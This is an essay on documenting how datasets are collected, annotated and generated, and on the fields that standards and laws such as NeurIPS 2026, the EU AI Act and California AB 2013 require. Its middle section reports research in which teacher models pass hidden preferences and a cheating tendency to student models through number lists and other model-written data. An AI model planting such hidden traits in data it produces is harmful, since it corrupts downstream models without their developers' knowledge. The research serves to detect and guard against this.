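A demographic summary wouldn't show how each group voted. Croissant's extension for responsible AI has a field for annotator demographics, and *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) uses DICES to illustrate it. If 10% of annotators belonged to a group and 44% of all votes were "toxic", the share of that group's votes that were "toxic" could be anything from 0% to 100%.

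More detailed records allow a user to do more:

| What the maker releases | What a user can do |
|---|---|
| Demographic summary | Notice that a group is missing from the pool |
| Separate votes without identifiers | Measure disagreement and change the cut-off |
| Separate votes with identifiers | Find careless annotators, allow for strict ones, and test a model on people it has not learned from |
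| Votes, identifiers and demographics | Compare groups and give their votes different weights |

With the most detailed records, the user in the 10% example could adapt the label to a different audience. On a forum where half the members belong to the mocked group, the expected share of "toxic" votes would be 60%, and the label would change, as it would for any audience in which the group makes up more than a quarter. The user could do this without paying for new labels, and without the maker having to predict who will use the data.

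Annotator identifiers are useful even without demographics. Aroyo and colleagues used answers and speed to identify 19 of their original 123 raters whose work they judged unreliable. Some of these raters had given every conversation the same label. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) includes a comparison model that learns annotators' habits using only annotator and item identifiers.

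Detailed records can also expose accidents in how the maker assigned items to annotators. In one hate-speech dataset, Maurer and colleagues found that posts with slang, misspellings and non-Latin characters had happened to go to more Hindu annotators, who tended to rate them as not hateful. This made Hindu annotators seem to react differently to such posts. A model might learn to treat these features as signs of harmless text. Maurer and colleagues couldn't check for batch effects, because none of their four datasets recorded which batch an item belonged to.

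Some dataset makers already keep these records. *GENDIS* (2026), a dataset of YouTube comments from India, Kenya and Nigeria labelled for how they treat gender, keeps the individual labels and reports the annotators' demographics and pay. Storing five labels for an item instead of one takes little extra space.

### Pay, platform and employer

There is less direct evidence that working conditions change labels. The accuracy bonus in Laux and colleagues' experiment had little effect, and the comparison of professionals with crowdworkers on surgical images did not isolate the employer's influence.

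How annotators are recruited may affect preference data. Kirk and colleagues applied their ranking method to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can compare language models. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly better there than among PRISM's paid participants. But Chatbot Arena's users also asked more often about practical tasks such as coding.

Pay may affect how carefully annotators read. Pei and Jurgens paid $12 an hour, and the typical annotator took 13 minutes to rate 50 comments, or about 16 seconds each. If they had paid a fixed amount per comment, anyone who stopped to think would have earned less per hour. A record of the pay rate, how the dataset's maker calculated it and how long annotators took would help users judge the risk that annotators rushed.

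In 2022, Díaz and colleagues proposed CrowdWorkSheets, a set of questions for dataset makers about how their data was annotated. The questions cover why they chose a platform, how much they paid, whose perspectives they wanted to include, and how they could communicate with annotators. An annotator who can ask about a confusing case may label it differently from one who has to guess.

An employer can also determine how annotators are allowed to label data. Miceli, Schuessler and Yang studied two companies that label images and reported in 2020 that clients and managers largely imposed their own interpretations on the annotators. In such a workplace, the client's identity and instructions may reveal more about the labels than the annotators' ages do.

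Some users will want to know about working conditions even if they don't affect the labels. A university may refuse to buy data from a supplier that underpays its workers, just as it may refuse to buy clothing from one. Hutchinson and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers undervalue work on datasets and so document it badly, which makes it look even less important. Recording who employed the annotators and what they earned would at least make their work visible.

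### Privacy, stereotypes and false answers

Demographic fields can harm annotators, who may have good reasons to hide their religion, ethnicity or sexuality from an employer or government. Biester and colleagues note that responsible practice is to collect no more personal information than a project needs. Dataset makers should ask only about characteristics that could plausibly affect the labels. Religion, for example, is relevant to a dataset on religious hatred but not to one of surgical images. Annotators should also be able to decline. This need not leave large gaps, since over 95% of POPQUORN's offensiveness annotators completed the demographic questionnaire.

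Group averages can encourage stereotypes. Expecting each person to behave like the average member of their group is called the ecological fallacy. In the 10% example, one in five members of the group does not find the comment toxic, and about 82% of the people who do find it toxic are outside the group. Keeping individual labels makes this mistake easier to avoid because users can see how much members of a group disagree.

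Some answers will also be false. Maurer and colleagues removed annotator identifiers with conflicting demographic answers, which might mean several people shared an account. Biester and colleagues removed one person who reported different demographics in different tasks. Repeating a question can catch some of these cases. If people misreport at random, groups will usually look more alike than they are, so a user is more likely to miss a real difference than to find a false one.

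Re-identification is hard to prevent when a dataset reports annotators' demographics. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) has a table that groups annotators by gender, age band, ethnicity, education and region. Even after the researchers removed rare combinations, some of the remaining ones had only one annotator in a given language. A colleague who knew that this person had taken part could pick out their entry.

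Replacing names with random codes only partly protects annotators' privacy, because the same code appears on all of a person's labels. Anyone who identifies the person once can read everything they said about race, sex or politics. Kirk and colleagues use such codes in PRISM, check for personal details and forbid users to identify participants, but they acknowledge that privacy risks remain, particularly because the conversations are sensitive.

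Broad categories reduce the risk. DICES describes its 104 retained raters by two genders, three age groups and five racial or ethnic groups, which gives 30 possible combinations with an average of about 3.5 raters in each. Makers can also publish the codes without the demographics, and share the data linking the two only with researchers who agree to conditions.

The maker could instead publish only each group's vote counts for each item, without any codes. For the mocked comment, the record might show that 8 out of 10 group members and 36 out of 90 others called it toxic. A user could still change the weights but couldn't follow one person from item to item. This works only with large panels. If an item has five annotators and only one belongs to the group, the group's total is that person's vote, so the maker would have to combine the counts for many similar items before publishing them.

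## What has to be recorded when a model writes or labels the data?

Some annotators are language models. A model has no privacy to protect, so a dataset's maker can describe it far more fully than a person, down to the exact words of its instructions. Models help to make data in four main ways. For a dataset of online comments, they might look like this:

| The model's job | Example | Facts that identify the annotator |
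|---|---|---|
| Writing examples | Inventing insults in a dialect that the dataset lacks | Base model and version, any further training, full prompt, settings, the real comments it imitated, rules for discarding output |
| Labelling | Marking each comment as toxic or not | Model and version, label names, definitions, examples in the prompt, settings |
| Drafting labels | Proposing a label that a person accepts or changes | The facts for labelling, plus what the person saw and how many drafts people changed |
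| Rating answers | Scoring two chatbot replies to a hostile comment | Model and version, scoring guide, settings, and which models wrote the replies |

The settings include the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is.

### A preference hidden in numbers

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. It arises in distillation, in which developers train a "student" model to imitate the output of a "teacher" model. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment, which has five steps:

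1. Give the teacher a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's question) telling it that it loves owls, for example.
2. Ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
3. Discard every answer that contains anything other than correctly formatted numbers.
4. Train a student, which starts as a copy of the same model without the system prompt, on the remaining lists.
5. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

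A control student learns from number lists that the same model wrote without the system prompt. If the student trained on lists written with the prompt names owls more often than the control does, it must have picked up the preference from the numbers.

Van der Weijden and colleagues kept 10,000 lists from each teacher and also tested preferences for actors and politicians. With Qwen2.5-7B and a teacher told to love Donald Trump, the student named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. A simple classifier could hardly tell a teacher's lists from the control lists (AUC 0.53).

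The effect was uneven. Students trained on lists from teachers that favored elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. Ministral barely changed.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning is fragile. LoRA saves computing resources by training a small add-on and leaving the original model unchanged. In their tests, the effect depended on the size of the add-on and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt. One student model named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in its training, but in 12.9% when tested without a system prompt. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%.

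Their title is probably too strong, because Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, got a preference to transfer while training a whole model, though a small one. Nief and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1, but Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found that students based on Llama 3.1 named the target animal almost every time. Nobody can yet predict from a model's name how susceptible it is.

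Traits more useful than a love of owls can also transfer. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters and had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions. A student trained on these answers counted correctly 44.1% of the time, up from 27.3%, while a control student scored 26.6%. Limiting the training to one part of the network raised the student's score to 59.8%. In another experiment, a student trained on a cheating teacher's number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of its chess games, up from 10.9% before training. That student also learned from the teacher's probabilities for 32 possible next tokens at each position, which an ordinary text dataset does not include.

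All these researchers implanted the trait on purpose. Their results show that model-written data can carry a hidden trait, but not how often it does so by accident.

### Why inspecting the data is not enough

Cloud and colleagues found that the owl preference transferred when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Tang and colleagues tested this condition more closely with Pythia, a family of small research models whose starting weights (the random numbers a model has before training) and training text order are known. They trained many students with different settings and counted how often a student gave the target animal a higher probability than every control student.

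| What teacher and student shared | Students that beat every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training text only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer is much stronger when teacher and student share a base model, but it can happen without one. Preferences passed even between Pythia and OLMo, which have different designs, although only 14% of those students beat every control.

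Hadley and Gultepe suspect that a shared base helps because a prompt about owls shifts the teacher's numbers through accidental connections in the network, which have nothing to do with the meaning of "owl". A student with the same connections could then learn the preference from the numbers. To test this, they added random noise to both models' weights. Noise should weaken a signal that depends on meaning, but the transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Google's Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that this can't be the whole explanation, since some preferences passed between models with different starting weights.

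If transfer depends on how closely the teacher model that wrote the data is related to the student model trained on it, the same file can be risky for one user and nearly harmless for another. Inspecting the file alone cannot show which user is at risk. But a user who knows which model wrote the data can start from a different base model, or test the trained student for traits the teacher is known to have.

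*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) presents a method that approximately recovers the teacher's prompt from the data, even when students trained on that data do not pick up the trait. If such methods become reliable and need little compute, they could catch some problems that are missing from a record. Knowing the generating model would still help. Hadley and Gultepe found traces of some teachers' biases by calculating how the data would change the parent model during training, which they could do only because they knew the parent.

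The record should include the system prompt as well as the model's name. In Cloud and colleagues' design, the same model serves as the teacher and writes the control lists, so "written by Qwen2.5-7B" would be true of both datasets. Only the system prompt distinguishes them. If the maker has trained the teacher further, the record should include that training too. Tang and colleagues trained several teachers to prefer bears, using documents that mentioned the preference in different places. When the statements came at the start of each document instead of the end, the teacher was about as biased but passed on much less of its bias.

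Records of models can also be wrong. Tang and colleagues found that some Pythia variants had the same starting weights, although they were released as having different ones. The team had to retrain two models before running the comparison in the table.

### Prompts as annotation instructions

When a model labels data, its prompt does the job of the annotators' instructions, so one might expect the definitions in the prompt to determine the labels. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, tested this by moving definitions to the wrong labels. A prompt might, for example, attach the definition of a march to the label "rally". A model that follows the definitions should then call a march a "rally". These are the results for Mistral-7B, a small open model, on 1,000 texts of each kind:

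| Texts | Followed the new definition | Kept the original label |
|---|---|---|
| News of protests in the United States | 10.8% | 55.8% |
| Reports of political violence in Pakistan | 12.9% | 20.9% |
| Sentences from party manifestos | 3.2% | 30.3% |

In the remaining cases the model gave another label or an invalid answer. Further training on human-labelled examples made it more accurate under the normal definitions, but also more likely to keep the original label when the definitions were changed. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a model is applying the definitions in its prompt.

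Examples had more influence. Many labelling systems find the labelled texts most similar to the new one and add them to the prompt. For the reports from Pakistan, Mishra and colleagues swapped the definitions of "assassination" and "terrorism" but left the old labels on the examples. Measured against the swapped definitions, the model scored 0.370 on a scale where 1 is perfect. When they relabelled the examples to match, it scored 0.739.

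Another method, which used no language model, gave each text the most common label among its most similar examples. On the Pakistani test reports, it achieved 93% of the improvement that the examples had brought. A model that labels in this way largely passes on the judgments of whoever labelled the examples, so a user also needs the provenance of those examples.

The swapped definitions are artificial, and the tests covered only English political texts and a few open models. But a similar conflict could easily arise if someone revises a definition without relabeling the old examples. The maker should therefore record the whole prompt, including label names, definitions and examples. If a search picks different examples for each text, the maker has to publish the collection of examples and the search method, or save the finished prompt for every item.

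Model labels are not necessarily worse than human ones. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared the two on tasks from 14 published papers. Agreement between models and people closely tracked agreement among people, on both easy and hard tasks, and 165 crowdworkers agreed with the human labels less than the models did. For these tasks, a user who hired crowdworkers instead of using a model might have ended up with less reliable data.

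### What "human-validated" can hide

Dataset makers often save time by having a model draft the labels and people correct them. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) used this method to build a test of how well models extract Croissant fields from papers about datasets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted 30 fields for each of 102 papers. At least three people compared every draft with the paper, which is careful validation by ordinary standards, and they replaced 12.3% of the drafts with their own values.

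The makers then repeated the process on ten of the papers, starting from drafts by GPT-5.4 instead. They scored the same models against both sets of answers.

| Model tested | Score when Sonnet 4.5 wrote the drafts | Score when GPT-5.4 wrote the drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.824 | 0.634 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.673 | 0.930 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.708 | 0.645 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.608 | 0.678 |
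| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.695 | 0.681 |

Whichever model wrote the drafts came out far ahead. A company choosing between Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 would have picked a different winner depending on which of them wrote the drafts, and the phrase "human-validated" leaves that out. The choice of drafter would hardly have affected a comparison between two unrelated models, because the scores of all systems other than the two drafters changed by only 0.026 on average and their ranking stayed much the same. The scores of two relatives of the drafters, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 Mini, changed somewhat more. Ten papers are too few to measure these smaller shifts precisely, but the reversal between the two drafters is very large. Arda and colleagues sensibly leave the model that wrote the drafts out of their ranking.

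A randomised experiment supports the obvious explanation that people tend to accept plausible suggestions. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 annotators to tag quotes from community conversations with themes such as vaccine hesitancy, some with a model's suggested tags and others without. Those who saw suggestions largely accepted them, which significantly changed the distribution of labels and raised the models' measured performance. The suggestions did not save time. In the main experiment, annotators without them averaged 54 seconds per quote, while those with GPT-4's suggestions averaged 66 to 79, perhaps partly because they also had to rate the suggestions.

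"Human-validated" can describe labels that people wrote before seeing any model's answer, or model-written labels that people left unchanged. A dataset's maker can distinguish these cases by recording which model wrote the drafts, whether annotators saw them before deciding, and how many they changed. Keeping each draft beside its final label takes almost no effort and lets users count the changes themselves. The drafts can't show what people would have written without them, so the maker should also have people label some items without seeing a draft.

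### Models that rate answers

CroissantMiner also used a model, GLM-5, to score the longer answers. On a sample of 200 answers, GLM-5 agreed with the human verdict 71.5% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other (72.0%). In 45 of the 57 disagreements, it was more lenient than the people, and it was too lenient more often with answers from other companies' models (26.1%) than with answers from Anthropic's (13.8%). The scoring guide also matters. On an earlier set of 60 answers, GLM-5's agreement with people fell from 0.890 to 0.708, on a scale where 1 is perfect, after the makers revised the guide and corrected the reference answers.

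A model that only grades text can also pass on its preferences. In some of Tang and colleagues' experiments, the student wrote all the text itself, and the teacher supplied only the probability it would have given to each possible next token. The preference for bears still transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. These probabilities carry much more information than a score out of ten, so ordinary ratings may transfer less. Still, a record that named only the author of the text would omit the teacher, even though the teacher's grading changed the student.

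### Annotators who use a chatbot without saying so

A dataset maker can't record the use of a model it doesn't know about. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 30–40% of crowdworkers used language models when asked to produce text. Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that 34% of participants on Prolific admitted to using them for open-ended questions. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed model-written answers.

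The true number is probably higher, because reliable detection isn't yet possible. The researchers mostly relied on writing style and suspiciously fast answers, and those with more crowdsourcing experience reported more cases. Nine of the survey's 155 respondents said they had used AI to fill in parts of it.

A ticked box shows even less evidence of model use than a written paragraph does. Suppose that 34% of annotators paste every comment into the same chatbot and copy its answer. In about 22% of randomly chosen five-person panels, at least three people would do so, and the majority label would be one model's output. This example illustrates the risk rather than estimating it, because the 34% figure comes from writing tasks and includes occasional users.

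Of the 44 researchers who noticed model-written answers, 25 removed them, 12 kept some with a warning label and 6 kept some with no special treatment. Someone who later downloads the data needs to know which of these happened. Dataset makers can record whether they allowed models, what precautions they took, how long each answer took, how many answers they suspected and what they did with those answers. They can also ask annotators whether they used a model, and promise that admitting it won't affect their pay. Nine of the 44 learned of model use because workers volunteered the information.

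### Training on the output of earlier models

Researchers also worry that undisclosed model text could harm later models trained on it. In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues reported that when each generation of models trains on the previous generation's output, the models deteriorate, losing rare content first. This effect is known as model collapse.

Suppose one document in a set of 1,000 uses a rare dialect. A model learns the exact proportions and writes 1,000 new documents, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of using the dialect. The chance that none of them uses it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If each new set replaces the last as training data, a dialect that has disappeared can't come back, and the chance that it is gone after ten generations is about 84%.

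Gerstgrasser and colleagues objected, also in 2024, that developers don't usually throw away their old data. When they added each generation's output to the original data instead of replacing it, the models did not collapse. In the example, the original document would stay in the data but make up a shrinking share of it. The two results are compatible, and the disagreement is mostly about which better describes how developers will train models in future.

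For a single dataset, it is useful to record the share of model-written text, whether the dataset still includes the human-written originals, and whether the model's output was filtered or checked. Collection dates also help, because text gathered before chatbots became common is much less likely to contain their output.

### Is a yes-or-no field enough?

The simplest record is a field stating whether a dataset contains synthetic data, which the machine-learning conference NeurIPS requires. A "yes" gives developers a useful reason to ask more questions, but it applies equally to a dataset with 1% model-written comments and one with 99%. It also doesn't show whether the generating model is related to the one they plan to train.

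A "no" may be more misleading. If people wrote all the comments and a model drafted all the labels, a maker who takes "synthetic data" to mean synthetic text could honestly answer "no". A maker whose crowdworkers used chatbots without the maker's knowledge would also answer "no". The field should at least offer "unknown" and ask about texts and labels separately.

A fuller record can still be short. The maker can store each prompt once, number it and attach a short line to every item, such as "text by a person; label drafted by model A, version 2, with prompt 3; changed by annotator 17". CroissantMiner similarly stamps each extraction with a code calculated from its prompt. Software can write these lines as it produces the data. Someone who tries to reconstruct them later may find that the model is no longer available. Van der Weijden and colleagues had to use open models partly because OpenAI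 had withdrawn the fine-tuning service that Cloud and colleagues had used for their main experiments.

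## Which fields do standards and laws ask for?

A documentation standard lists fields that anyone may choose to fill in. A law can require some developers to fill them in, and a conference can do much the same by rejecting papers about undocumented datasets. The table compares the main standards and laws by family of field. "Required" means somebody has to give an answer, and "optional" means the field exists but nobody has to use it. The last row shows who can see the answers, because developers can't choose a dataset using information that only a regulator can see. Four columns cover documents that the European Union's AI Act requires.

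| | Croissant | NeurIPS 2026 | Data and Trust Alliance | EU Annex IV (high-risk systems) | EU Annex XI (general-purpose models) | EU Annex XII (general-purpose models) | EU public summary (general-purpose models) | California AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection context | Optional | Required | Optional | Required | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Processing | Optional | Required | Optional | Required | Required | Required | Required for copyright and illegal content only | Required |
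| Annotation | Optional | Required | Absent | Required | Absent | Absent | Absent | Types of labels only |
| Who sees the answers | Anyone with the file | Reviewers, then the public | Whoever receives the data | Regulators | Regulators, on request | Developers who build on the model | The public | The public |

Annotation has the most gaps. No law in the table gives the public or a downstream developer the instructions that annotators received.

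### Standards for datasets

A Croissant file describes a dataset in enough detail for software to load it. The NeurIPS (2026) hosting guidelines list the compulsory core fields, which include the dataset's name, web address, licence, files and columns. One of these fields, "source", specifies only where software should read a value from. A file can therefore be valid without recording who collected the data or how.

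Provenance belongs in Croissant's extension for responsible AI, where every field is optional. The 2024 version had 20:

| Subject | Fields |
|---|---|
| Collection | Description of the collection, type of collection, timeframe, missing data, raw data |
| Processing | Preprocessing, manipulation, filling of gaps |
| Annotation | Protocol, platform, analysis of the raw annotations, annotations per item, annotator demographics, software used to annotate |
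| Use and upkeep | Limitations, biases, use cases, social impact, sensitive information, maintenance plan |

The annotators' instructions would go in the protocol field. The field is free text, so one maker might paste in the full instructions and another might write a single sentence.

In 2026 NeurIPS made a smaller set of fields compulsory for papers that present a dataset. Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026), who chair the conference's track for datasets, explain in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* that they want to reduce misuse, biased results and misleading conclusions. They chose the fields together with the Croissant team:

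- limitations, including uses that the authors advise against
- known or suspected biases
- personal or sensitive information
- use cases, with evidence that the data measures what it is supposed to measure
- social impact
- whether the dataset contains synthetic data
- source datasets
- provenance activities, meaning collection, preprocessing and annotation

The provenance field requires by far the most detail. For collection, authors give the period, the geographic scope, any instruments, and the prompts or generator used to produce any synthetic data. For preprocessing, they describe the cleaning and filtering steps in enough detail for someone to repeat them. For annotation, they give the labels, the instructions, the quality checks and, where available, a measure of annotator agreement.

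NeurIPS also asks authors to describe the "human teams" and platforms that did the work, but doesn't ask for annotators' demographics. The guidelines mention gender and age only as examples of sensitive information. Authors could fully meet the conference's standard for documenting a dataset of racist comments without reporting the annotators' ethnicity. Leaving out demographics seems reasonable for surgical images, but it is a gap for comments about identity. The guidelines also don't require authors to release each annotator's separate labels.

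The use-cases field may be more valuable than its name suggests. To fill it in, the makers of the pig datasets in the UCR archive would have had to explain what real-world concept a pig's identity number represents and for which uses they had shown the data to be valid. Clinical monitoring would have been hard to justify as one of those uses.

Reviewers check that the answers are there, and leaving them out may be grounds for rejection. But the four hosting platforms that NeurIPS prefers fill in only the core fields automatically, so authors have to write the rest themselves. If the format can't hold a full answer, they may use the field to point to a section of their paper. A person still has to check whether the provenance field leaves out the annotation instructions, because a program can confirm only that the field contains text.

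The Data and Trust Alliance, a business group, wrote a standard for companies that buy and share data, and the standards organisation OASIS is now turning it into an open one. Bobbit, a Cisco engineer who co-chairs the OASIS committee, lists the standard's eight areas in *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI*: source, lineage (what has happened to the data over time), legal rights, privacy and protection, recency, data type, intended use and restrictions. Three of these are mostly about permission, and none is about annotation. A buyer might learn from the lineage that a supplier had labelled some comments, and still not know what question the annotators answered. The list suits sales records better, because they don't depend on annotators' judgements.

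The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a draft at an earlier stage, called a "zero draft" because NIST's AI consortium prepares it as a starting point for the International Organization for Standardization. The September 2025 version is not binding and contains one template for datasets and another for models.

NIST's approach is slow, and Bajcsy and Keyrouz (2026) propose a faster one in *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation*. They compare the draft's headings and words with those in about 1.6 million documentation files from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, so that the template can follow what developers write. This would help with new terms and new kinds of model. But they explicitly treat common practice as best practice, which is risky for the fields that people neglect. Most dataset makers don't publish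 their annotation instructions, so a template based on common practice might drop them, even if they strongly affect the labels.

### European Union law

The AI Act sets separate duties for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models, which other developers build into their own products. According to the National Law Review (2026), high-risk systems include those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, as well as AI inside products such as medical devices.

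Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to consider where their data came from and how it was collected and prepared, including labelling and cleaning. They must also state what the data is supposed to measure, look for biases and gaps, and account for the place and setting in which people will use the system. These duties come close to requiring a check that the data is fit for a stated use. Providers must also consider the original purpose of collection, but only for personal data, which could include X-rays of patients who were already receiving treatment but not recordings of pigs.

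Annex IV requires the provider to write "datasheets" covering the provenance and scope of the training data, how the provider obtained and selected it, the labelling procedures and the cleaning methods. Regulators can inspect this file, but customers have no general right to see it. Customers receive instructions for use, which must include information about the training data only "when appropriate". A hospital that buys a pneumonia detector may therefore never see the labelling procedure.

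The rules for general-purpose models require three documents. The Annex XI file, which goes to regulators on request, covers the type and provenance of the data, how the developer obtained, selected and filtered it, and how they checked for unsuitable sources and bias. The Annex XII file goes to developers who build on the model and needs to cover only the type and provenance of the data and the methods of curation. Developers of most open-source models are exempt from both files but must publish the third document, a summary of the training content.

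The six-page template for this public summary covers public and private datasets, crawled websites, data from users and synthetic data. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) describe its origin and structure in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* ("GPAI" stands for general-purpose AI). The template's section on processing covers only respect for copyright holders who have opted out and the removal of illegal content. According to the Act's preamble, the summary should help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, to enforce their rights. The summary is mainly about permission, which helps to explain why the template has no field for annotators or their instructions.

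Blankvoort and colleagues tried to find out why the template includes some fields and omits others that seemed just as plausible. They could not, because officials finished the template in private. There may be good reasons for the selection, but outsiders cannot compare them with the evidence on which fields affect a model.

The dates changed in July 2026, when an amendment known as the AI Omnibus took effect. Leaseurope (2026), a trade association, gives the new dates for high-risk systems:

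| Duty | Date |
|---|---|
| Files and public summary for new general-purpose models | In force since August 2, 2025; enforced since August 2, 2026 |
| The same for models released before August 2, 2025 | August 2, 2027 |
| Article 10 and Annex IV for stand-alone high-risk systems | December 2, 2027 (previously August 2, 2026) |
| Article 10 and Annex IV for high-risk systems inside other products | August 2, 2028 |

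Annex IV is the only one of the four documents that mentions labelling procedures, so with the delay, no European provider has to write these down before December 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Omnibus also widens the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias. This might help developers check how their systems treat different groups, but it is separate from what they must disclose.

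The European Commission can now enforce the duties for general-purpose models. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, and fine the model's provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### California and Asia

California's AB 2013 has applied since January 1, 2026. Anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians must publish documentation of its training data, including a "high-level summary" of the datasets. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111* reproduces the twelve categories that the summary has to cover:

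| Subject | Categories |
|---|---|
| Collection | Sources or owners; how the datasets serve the system's purpose; period of collection; dates of first use |
| Processing | Whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why; use of synthetic data |
| Annotation | Types of labels |
| Size and rights | Number of data points; intellectual property; purchase or licensing; personal information; aggregate consumer information |

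For Civil Comments, "toxicity and mentions of identity" would fully answer a question about what the labels cover, but readers wouldn't learn from it that annotators labeling a reply couldn't see the comment before it.

Morrison Foerster's *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (2026) points out that the law also applies to companies that fine-tune or substantially modify someone else's model, so a downstream user may itself have to make disclosures. The law exempts systems used only for security or for flying aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal agencies.

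An early version of the bill called for a "description of each dataset". Legislators replaced this with the high-level summary. In an article, the law firm ECJ interprets the change as recognition that a developer's selection of datasets may be proprietary. But ECJ doubts that a single summary of all the datasets would satisfy the law, since a list of sources alone wouldn't show which dataset came from which owner.

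The difference matters to a downstream user. Suppose a developer trains a moderation model on comments from 2015 to 2017 and news articles from 2020 to 2026. "Collected between 2015 and 2026" is true of the data as a whole, but a user couldn't tell from it that the training data includes no comments from after 2017.

In *AI's Black Box Has Entered the Chain of Title*, Brinsa (2026) describes Japan's voluntary code of August 25, 2026. Generative AI providers that accept the code publish an overview of each model's architecture, training methods, training data categories and data collection methods. They can decline a principle if they explain why, and the government plans to publish a list of the providers that notify it. The code covers foreign companies that serve Japanese users.

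Japan's code also lets people question providers, which the European and Californian summaries don't. A copyright holder preparing legal action can name a web address and ask whether the provider trained on material from it. A user who finds that a model's output closely resembles an existing work can ask a similar question. The answers are more precise than any summary could be, but they only cover copying. Brinsa sees it as an obvious weakness that companies with clean records are the most likely to sign up to the code.

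A few rules address annotation directly. China's interim measures on generative AI have required providers since August 2023 to write clear labelling rules, train their annotators and check samples of the work, and regulators can ask providers to explain their labelling rules. A voluntary national standard on the security of data annotation followed in November 2025. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance of January 2025 on medical devices that use AI recommends that manufacturers describe their annotators' expertise, training and instructions, and how they settled disagreements, which matches the evidence from surgical images. Unlike the drafters of general laws, the FDA judges one device for one use, so it can ask about the labels behind that device.

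### What developers have published

To judge the European summaries, Blankvoort and colleagues split the template into 242 small questions, such as whether the provider gives a name and whether it gives a contact address. They scored each answer 0, ½ or 1 and gave important questions more weight. The scores for clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up a document's "transparency", and those for accessibility and comprehension make up its "usefulness".

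In January 2026 they searched for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none. They did find four from smaller developers, plus a Microsoft document with a similar structure:

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
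| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

The order of the top four is not very reliable. Blankvoort and colleagues say each overall score is the average of a document's section scores, but SmolLM3's section scores for usefulness average about 70%, not the reported 86%. One person did the scoring and a second checked it, so there is also no independent measure of agreement. Phi-4's low score is clearer. Microsoft answered a question about whether it had used public data by writing that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". However, Microsoft may not have meant the document as the legally required summary, since it doesn't carry that title.

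A high score means that a developer completed the template well, but a downstream user may still learn little. Bria scored 94.7% for usefulness even though it trained only on licensed data, and the template has few questions about such data. Apertus scored close to full marks on a form with no questions about annotators.

OpenAI published summaries shortly before enforcement began. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) bears the date July 29, four days before the Commission gained its powers. The most recent is OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from September 2. These are some of its answers:

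| Field | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Latest date of collection | No later than August 6, 2026 |
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl |
| Period of crawling | About March 2013 to May 2026 |
| Most relevant domain names | Kinds of site, such as patent repositories and legal resources, with no domain named |
| Models that wrote synthetic data | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, and unnamed internal and outside models |
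| Measures against illegal content | May include automated filters, keyword rules, matching against known files, and classifiers |

Some of these fields are useful. A user can infer from the latest collection date which events the model can't have read about. The names of the generating models are a starting point for anyone worried about hidden traits in synthetic data, but the prompts, which also mattered in the subliminal-learning experiments, are missing.

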